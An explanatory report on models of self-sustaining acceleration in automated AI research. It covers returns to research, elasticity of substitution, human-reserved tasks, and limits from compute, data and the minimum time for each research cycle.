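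Some critics accept that acceleration is possible but expect it to end quickly. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt it would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI argues that if research needs both compute and labour, acceleration could last only until compute became the bottleneck (quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data from four AI companies to test whether compute and labour can replace each other.

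Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about fitting the growth law to historical data. When they applied it to productivity in the whole American economy, their best estimate of r was about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the measured growth in research had no effect on productivity. The evidence for chess was stronger, but still weaker than they wanted. For the AI fields, they had too little data to test whether the law fits. The law may fail in a laboratory where research labour grows a thousandfold in a few months, because all the historical evidence comes from much slower growth.

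Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined, including the growth of research staff. Companies could measure the growth rate of efficiency by recording how much compute each new model needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

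### How long acceleration could last

No algorithm can make a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist, so r must eventually fall to zero. Human population growth shows how acceleration can end. According to Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 140 years from 800 million, and 40 years from 3.2 billion, reaching 6.4 billion in 2000. Growth has slowed since then.

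Davidson and Houlden guess that, when AI first automates research, its training could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. The range comes from comparing AI training with human learning, then estimating how much better than human learning an algorithm could be. They admit this involves a lot of guesswork. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at this efficiency limit.

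Their median values lead to surprisingly mild self-sustaining acceleration. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 44 doublings away, r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings. By then, according to their equations, progress is only about a sixth faster than it was just after automation. The one-off jump in research labour had already made progress eight times as fast, so it accounts for nearly all the extra speed at these values.

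With r at 2.5, however, the pace of progress doubles about every five doublings of software, and acceleration lasts much longer because r has further to fall. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60 percent that AI makes more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about 20 percent that it makes more than ten. A large enough one-off speed-up could produce either outcome without self-sustaining acceleration, even with r below 1.

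All of these calculations hold compute fixed. If AI also designed better chips, and robots built the factories to make them, compute would become part of the feedback loop. Forethought argues that the r values of the separate loops can then be added. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would not accelerate alone, but it would if chip design contributed another 0.3. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and about 90 percent once AI and robots also produce the chips. Factories take far longer to build than algorithms take to test, so this acceleration could begin much later and more slowly than one driven by software alone.

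## What happens when only part of the research is automated

Those estimates assume that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part doesn't speed up when AI becomes more efficient, and it can limit how fast the rest proceeds. How much it does so depends on whether a laboratory can make up for scarce human work with plentiful AI work.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0, the laboratory needs the inputs in fixed proportions. If every experiment needs one human approval, for example, adding AI agents doesn't help once approvals run out. Between 0 and 1, more of one input partly makes up for a lack of the other. A laboratory short of people with good judgement can have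 AI run many of the candidate experiments instead of only the best ones, though each extra run helps less. Above 1, the laboratory can do without one input if it has enough of the other.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) states that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is no higher than 1 in today's economy, and that the scarcer of the two limits output.

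### Essential tasks that stay slow

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower-improving ones grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to research, arguing that growth may depend less on what people and machines do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Between 1943 and 2016, the fastest computers became more than 100 billion times faster at arithmetic, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

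In their model, if σ is below 1, a one-time automation of some research tasks makes research more productive but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Machines become so plentiful on the automated tasks that adding more hardly helps, and the number of human researchers sets the limit. But if σ equals 1, growth can explode even while people do half the tasks in both research and production, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough.

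Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much these bottlenecks limit progress. He assumes that a research team has a fixed budget, spends a third of it on machines, and has a σ of 0.5. Even if all its machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, making the AI infinitely productive would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

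Taking over human tasks matters far more. An infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of them could make progress up to 4 times as fast, and one that took over 90 percent could make it up to 225 times as fast. On the same assumptions, progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however much AI improves. Once AI has taken over 80 percent, reaching that speed requires machines only about ten times as productive as they are now.

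Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy: growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Even after machines take over a task, much of the benefit takes time to arrive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the gains from automation have come mainly from machines continuing to improve faster than people at the tasks they have taken over, by at least 3 percentage points a year.

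The value of 0.5 for σ is the typical estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study compared different combinations of people, not of people and machines. Benjamin Jones also expects AI's effect to vary by field. It could be enormous where nearly all the work is thinking, as in software design, and modest where experiments make up much of the work. AI research involves a lot of both thinking and experiments.

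### Reserving 5 percent of the tasks for people

Tadepalli derives the most research that a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour:

maximum research capacity = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is again the number of human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI does. Without AI, capacity would equal L.

Suppose a law permanently reserves 5 percent of research tasks for people, counting tasks by the time they took before automation. At Tarn, which has 300 researchers, these tasks used to occupy 15 people. Once AI does everything else, all 300 can work on them, so each reserved task gets 20 times as much labour. At σ = 0, this limits the laboratory's research capacity to 20 times what its people could do without AI. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, which raises the limit by another factor of 20, to 400 times.

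| Tasks left to people | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times | about 2,200 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 134,000 times |

The last column uses Tadepalli's preferred value of σ. At 0.83, the highest value he considers, the ceiling with 5 percent reserved would be about 45 million times. A small reserve could therefore be a severe limit or hardly any limit in practice, depending on σ.

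In this model, the law also wouldn't hold back Tarn's research until its AI labour exceeded that of 5,700 researchers, 19 times its human staff. Below that level, the reserved tasks wouldn't need all 300 people, so some of them would work alongside AI on the other tasks.

Even so, if some tasks are permanently reserved for people, any acceleration eventually ends. Suppose a laboratory's people alone would need six months for the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and λ and β are both 0.5 in the growth law. If AI labour became practically unlimited overnight, with 5 percent of tasks reserved and σ at 0.5, research capacity would rise 400-fold. Progress would become only 20 times as fast, because much of the extra effort would duplicate other work, and the first doubling would take nine days. But improvements would keep getting harder to find, and capacity could rise no further. After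 about 14 months, efficiency would be 400 times its starting level, and the next doubling would again take six months. The people alone would have needed 23 years to reach that level.

In reality, AI labour would grow over time, and progress could accelerate while capacity was still rising towards the ceiling. The laboratory could also raise the ceiling by hiring, since twice as many people can do twice as much of the work reserved for people, but the acceleration would then depend on an outside input.

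The ceiling may be too low because Tadepalli assumes that people's productivity on their own tasks is fixed. AI could help with those tasks, for example by summarising an experiment before a person approves it. If this made people 20 percent faster every year, the ceiling would rise by 20 percent a year. But a person needs some minimum time to understand a decision, and anyone who takes less than that approves it without understanding it.

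### Acceleration while people still have work

The ceiling can rise without limit if people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking, even if that share never reaches zero. Aghion and colleagues examine the case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If the fraction is 10 percent and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 23 percent a year with the same number of people, because they concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth is steady but does not accelerate, because the pace of automation is fixed in advance.

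In Tadepalli's model, AI progress determines how quickly the human share of research shrinks. Better AI takes over more tasks, which raises the ceiling on research speed, and faster research then produces better AI. Progress can therefore accelerate indefinitely even though people always have some tasks left to do.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, several fields of research improve one another and higher output funds more research. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in this model if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues regard this as only indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

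### Two conditions

For self-sustaining acceleration, Tadepalli requires two things to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of AI research labour that a given stock of chips supplies. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He defines a return for each:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, the supply of AI labour rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal r from the previous section.

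Like r, both returns measure doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort: the efficiency returns measure how many times the supply of AI labour doubles, and the capability returns how many times the ceiling doubles. In the long run, growth speeds up if the lower of the two is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling doubles whenever people's share falls by 29 percent, for example from 5 to 3.5 percent.

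The next table shows why a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. It gives research capacity at σ = 0.5, as a multiple of what the people could do without AI.

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% | AI can do 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 990 times | 92 | 917 | 991 |
| 9,900 times | 99 | 5,025 | 9,822 |

Down the first column, AI labour grows a hundredfold but research capacity less than doubles, because people still have to do 10 percent of the tasks. Along the first row, AI becomes able to do almost everything, but capacity stops at 100 because the laboratory's total labour, counting people and AI together, stays at 100 times its original level. Capacity keeps growing only if both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do increase, as they do along the diagonal from 55 to 917 to 9,822.

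### Putting numbers on the conditions

Tadepalli's efficiency returns are the 1.07 reported earlier, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because doing so requires a list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories but publishes only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes only 46 percent of this growth to better software, because some of it came from larger training runs.

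He then uses the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's collection to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Together, these figures imply that better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69 percent a year. The capability condition requires a fall of only about 28 percent a year if laboratory staff keeps growing at the rate it has been and σ is 0.61. The capability returns are the ratio of the estimated fall to the required one, both expressed as continuous rates, which is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

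Both returns are above 1 at the central estimates. To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges based on published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. In these simulations, a shortage of AI labour is much more likely to prevent acceleration than the remaining human tasks are. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth satisfies both conditions, while 85 percent of draws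 in the fastest fifth do.

Permanently reserving part of the research for humans would prevent runaway acceleration through the capability condition. Tadepalli points out that limiting efficiency would also work, and that the central estimate of efficiency returns would need to fall by only about 6 percent. To impose such a limit, a government would first need a far better measurement of efficiency than anyone has published.

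### Weak points in the capability estimate

The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But length is a poor measure of difficulty for some of the work that matters most. Deciding which of ten ideas to pursue may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of coding. If people are left with such decisions, a longer time horizon is little help in predicting how soon AI will take them over.

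METR's tasks also differ from real research. They have a clear scope and are scored automatically. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, they average 3.2, and none scores above 8. Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli has to extend the pattern in these 15 tasks to projects that last weeks or months.

When he fits the same pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent. With his other central values unchanged, this lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, which still satisfies the condition.

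The value of σ is no better established. Tadepalli says nobody has estimated it for AI labour and human researchers, and he takes 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI. The closest evidence is Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ between research compute and research labour. They get 2.58 when they count all research compute, and about zero when they count only experiments at the scale of frontier models. With σ at zero and the other central values unchanged, the capability returns are again about 1.4. Under both pessimistic assumptions, they fall to about 0.5, and the remaining human tasks would prevent acceleration.

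Tadepalli also assumes that current trends continue. If he had used the slower growth of the time horizon over 2019–2025, when it doubled every 196 days, the capability returns would be 2.3. It would matter more if the trend ended. If AI never learned to do the last few percent of tasks, or a law reserved them for people, the human share would stop shrinking and the capability returns would fall to zero, however high they had been.

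The model leaves out some things that could make acceleration more likely. It would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, as if the laboratory had more copies of an ordinary AI researcher. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasts emphasise.

The model also leaves out experimental compute, a larger omission with the opposite effect. A laboratory in the model can never run short of chips for experiments, but in practice, faster researchers may wait longer for results. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that researchers would need to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress.

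### When laboratories are slow to hand over tasks

The laboratory in Tadepalli's model always maximises its research output, so it uses AI for every task on which AI helps, as soon as it can. Benjamin Jones adds the condition that AI takes over a task only where it produces more per dollar than a person. Neither allows for an adoption gap. If the gap is large, α has to be the share of tasks that AI actually does, which may be well below the share it could do.

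The effect depends on how the gap changes over time. If people always do twice the share of tasks they need to, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is a quarter as high as it could be. Research is slower, but as AI improves, the ceiling still rises at the same percentage rate as it would without the gap, so the capability condition is unaffected.

Suppose a laboratory always takes three months to hand over a task after AI becomes able to do it. This delay hardly matters while AI improves slowly, but if AI improves a hundredfold in three months, people will still be doing many tasks that AI can already do. Growth could keep accelerating, but capabilities could not reach infinity in finite time, because the ceiling on any day would depend on what AI could do three months earlier.

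A laboratory could also hand over work at a pace that doesn't depend on AI's progress, for instance because staff can reorganise only so many teams a year. If people's share of the work then fell by the same percentage every year, growth would settle at a steady rate, as in the example from Aghion and colleagues, even if AI could already do everything. If managers kept a fixed share of tasks for people out of caution, the effect would be the same as if a law required it. In both cases, AI research could be fully automatable without self-sustaining acceleration.

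Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, which allows a rough check on how fast one company is handing over work. If everything else counts as human work, people's share fell from 99 to 74 percent, an annualized decline of about 50 percent. That is faster than the 28 percent annual decline that Tadepalli's central values require.

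But some of the fall presumably came from models trained with more compute, which the condition excludes. If better software accounts for 46 percent of the fall, as Tadepalli assumes for the time horizon, the fall due to software is about 27 percent a year, almost exactly at the threshold. Five months of one company's ratings of its own work aren't enough to tell whether it is above or below. The ceiling was also still very low in August. With people doing 74 percent of the tasks and σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on the other 26 percent would have raised research capacity by only about 80 percent.

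## Limits from compute, data and time

Even if AI did every research task, a laboratory would still need chips to test ideas and train models, data to train them on, and time for each run to finish. Tadepalli's two conditions cover only how far AI labour can replace human labour, so even if both hold, a shortage of compute, data or time could still limit acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

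If AI labour keeps doubling while the number of chips stays the same, the laboratory soon has more ideas than it can test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, this time between labour and experimental compute. If σ is above 1, careful design and small tests can make up for scarce chips, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. When labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour doubles research effort at σ = 0.5 and raises it about 270-fold at σ = 0.89. Once effort nears the ceiling, progress slows as improvements get harder to find. It could keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as algorithms got better. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff could then set off an intelligence explosion too.

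The estimate of σ comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The method infers σ from how companies respond to relative prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys many more chips per researcher. In the data, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in research compute per employee. This gives the σ of 2.58 reported earlier and suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop acceleration.

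Their second version counts experiments at the scale of the frontier model, rather than measuring raw compute. If the frontier model takes ten times as much compute to train as its predecessor, the same chips can run only a tenth as many such experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

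The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Suppose the price of compute halves, frontier training runs grow tenfold, and wages rise by 50 percent. Relative to wages, compute now costs a third of what it did, but a frontier-scale experiment costs more than three times as much. Suppose also that compute takes up a growing share of the company's spending. If we use the unit price, as in the first version, this suggests that the company can replace researchers with compute as compute gets cheaper. If we use the price of a frontier-scale experiment, as in the second, it suggests that the company can't do without compute even as experiments get more expensive.

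Neither version is clearly right. If only raw compute mattered, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate changes completely. The second version, however, rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed from year to year. Such a change matters most for the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory can run has never changed.

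The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu drop the 2024 data or use only DeepMind's data, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. More efficient algorithms don't help with this, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model equally, but better prediction might. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size reliably showed what would happen at full size, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests. A one-time gain of this kind wouldn't change the condition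 for acceleration, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests could keep relaxing the limit.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. Another option they propose is asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

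### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments may still find that its best ideas help only in bigger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test still left the total below 100 times.

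They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of neural network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Dividing compute better between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold. In total, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of it.

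The apparent stream of new ideas may therefore be largely two old ideas yielding larger gains as companies bought more compute. This would make the historical record a poor guide to a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. With laboratory staff growing at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, as in Tadepalli's estimate, r is 1.07 at frontier scale and 0.47 at small scale.

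Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the design is always twice as efficient as that Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capabilities C depend on algorithms A and training compute T:

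C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Under this formula, automated researchers could produce brilliant algorithms but have to wait for the chips to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why the past might be a poor guide. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that improve the results of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Epoch AI thinks such algorithms are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them, but it can't rule out that far better researchers would succeed.

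Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 10^22 operations, but the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17, about a hundred-thousandth as many. Over that range, a small error in the measured trend would become large. The experiments also leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains require larger runs.

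### Running short of data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that few recent changes to the algorithms themselves had a massive effect. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

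The comparison may understate the value of the designs. Patel and Han point out that much model research made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that this benefit doesn't show up as a saving in a small run. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which can train on more mediocre text without harm.

If data is the main source of progress, however, progress could run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages. If a tenth of an archive is worth training on, a perfect filter can raise the useful share at most tenfold. Automated researchers might find that filter in weeks instead of years, but better filtering would then bring no further gains.

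One reply is that models can write their own training data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one and kept 97 percent of its capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first. The method reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself create new ones. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data can extend a dataset without making models worse, though they know of no particular reason to think it can't.

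Tasks with checkable answers are a more promising source of training data. A model can attempt many problems in mathematics or programming, and a program can check which attempts succeeded, so the model can learn without new human text. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of data to be easier to expand than web text, partly because AI can help build the practice environments. Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's point that much past work on data consisted of trying different collections and seeing which produced the best model. Automated researchers could do this quickly.

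The reply is weaker in areas where answers can't be checked, and Ord expects that performance may plateau there. He adds that existing training data lacks much of what people know from context or can't put into words. A lack of data may therefore hold back progress in management or diplomacy but do little to limit it in programming.

### A minimum length for each cycle

Even with unlimited chips and data, improvements take time to build on one another. Ord calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the generation time and considers it a neglected part of the theory. A new model can't do research until it has been trained enough to be useful, but the growth law treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next.

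In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency took six months, and infinitely many doublings fitted into about 90 months. Suppose instead that each doubling takes one cycle, and that a cycle takes at least a month. The laboratory reaches this minimum after about 75 months and 26 doublings. Growth then stops accelerating, and efficiency doubles once a month. After 90 months, when efficiency would have become infinite without the minimum, it has doubled about 41 times, which multiplies it by roughly two trillion.

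Acceleration can continue if each cycle brings a larger gain than the last. If capability rises by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it is about 310 times its starting level after a year, and its growth rate is still rising. But by any given date the laboratory has completed a finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, so capability is still finite. If staff and chips are held constant, this acceleration is self-sustaining, but it can never become an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

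Capabilities can reach infinity only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. This happens if each cycle takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's arithmetic. If the cycles last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so capabilities never reach infinity. Ord proves that the size of the gains hardly matters by comparison. If infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, adding the same small amount in each is enough to reach infinity, but otherwise no finite gain per cycle is large enough.

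Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out soon if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, settle at a much faster steady rate once they can't get shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit on its capabilities.

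This also makes an explosion hard to recognise in advance. In the growth law, r above 1 always leads to infinity, but in Ord's more general model no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on later cycles and gains. He suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

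Research can still be fast in the steady phase, despite these limits. If automation made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### Acceleration that is narrow or brief

Many capabilities may also improve slowly even if AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making training efficient while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved slowly.

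For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, efficiency gains have to keep improving them. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency at first raises broad capabilities by 0.5 percent, but later by only 0.2 percent because the right training data are missing. If efficiency growth doubles from 10 to 20 percent a month over the same period, growth in broad capabilities falls from about 5 to 4 percent a month, so most users see progress slow down even though algorithms are improving faster.

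The division is a simplification. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and that gain could spread to almost everything. But a narrow measure can exaggerate progress. METR's time horizon could in principle go to infinity, but Ord notes that this would only mean a model completes the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The model might still be unable to keep learning on the job.

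Even narrow acceleration may be temporary if AI can improve only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, with $2 million spent on the first part and $98 million on the second. AI can improve only the second part. It halves that part's cost in six months, and each further halving takes 20 percent less time than the one before.

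| Halving of the second part's cost | Time it takes | Total cost afterwards | Overall efficiency gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | $51 million | 12% |
| Third | 3.8 months | $14.3 million | 18% |
| Fifth | 2.5 months | $5.1 million | 21% |
| Seventh | 1.6 months | $2.8 million | 17% |
| Ninth | 1 month | $2.2 million | 9% |

For a year and a half, this looks like self-sustaining acceleration. Then the $2 million that AI can't reduce becomes most of the remaining cost, and overall efficiency can never rise more than 50-fold. The example overstates the acceleration because it assumes the halvings keep getting faster. In the model they would slow down too, since the AI that produces them would hardly be improving.

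Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, which can also happen when a process is already close to perfect. If the programs that run on a chip use half its theoretical capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. A laboratory could tell whether it was in a growth spurt by recording which parts of training were improving and how much of the total cost they still made up.

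### When AI pays for its own chips

The discussion so far has treated compute as fixed or as coming from outside the feedback loop. But better AI also earns money, which buys more chips, and those chips help to improve AI further, so compute becomes part of the loop. This can happen across a whole economy or within one company, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it is already happening within companies. The extra revenue could relieve both compute limits by paying for more experiments and larger training runs.

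Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a system accelerates. They consider everything that can accumulate, such as better algorithms, chips and data, and how strongly an increase in each speeds up the growth of the others. Growth accelerates if these effects, combined across all the feedback loops, outweigh diminishing returns. Mathematically, the effects form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue, a measure of the system's overall feedback, must be above 1.

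Cunningham and colleagues simplify this to a sum of three channels. In the first, better AI improves algorithms directly. In the second, it raises output, which pays for training compute and data. In the third, the extra output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. Channels with strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 are enough together, with a sum of 1.1, even though none is enough alone. This version assumes that a 1 percent rise in output raises investment in compute and data by 1 percent.

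In one simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years, which is called a singularity. Five percent is enough because the feedback loops strengthen one another. The six years begin once AI has taken over this much work, so the result doesn't predict when that will happen. The model also assumes that AI can do research as well as people, and it measures improvement as more AI labour from the same compute. Ord argues that this makes it a model of an efficiency explosion, and in some ways a cautious one, since AI could also become more intelligent. But the equations treat growth as continuous, and if each cycle had a minimum length, growth could still become extremely fast but wouldn't reach infinity.

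The economic loop is limited because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy for long. If spending starts at 1 percent of output and triples every year while output grows by 5 percent a year, it exceeds total output in the fifth year. After that, compute could keep growing at the same pace only if the economy grew much faster or chips became much cheaper. Local opposition can interrupt the loop sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

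AI companies also still fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Investors provide the money partly because they expect better AI to earn it back, so a disappointing year could cut the companies' supply of chips even if the models kept improving.

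## How strong the feedback is at present

Investors keep funding more staff and chips, so AI would improve quickly even if it contributed nothing to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even if progress speeds up for a while, that is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

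### What would have to stay fixed

A laboratory could test the feedback directly by freezing its headcount, its training and experimental compute, and the chips that run its AI researchers, while still using each new model in its research. If each doubling of efficiency then took less time than the last, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. No frontier company is likely to run this test while it has rivals, so researchers have to estimate how much each input contributes.

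A one-off speed-up can look convincing at first and then fade. Suppose new staff and chips triple a laboratory's research effort every year, and λ and β are both 0.5 in the growth law, so efficiency also triples every year. Then AI tools quadruple that effort once. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but this uses up the easier improvements sooner, so two years later progress is only 20 percent faster than before the tools arrived. If the laboratory had frozen its staff and chips on the day it got the tools, progress would have fallen slightly below its old pace within a year.

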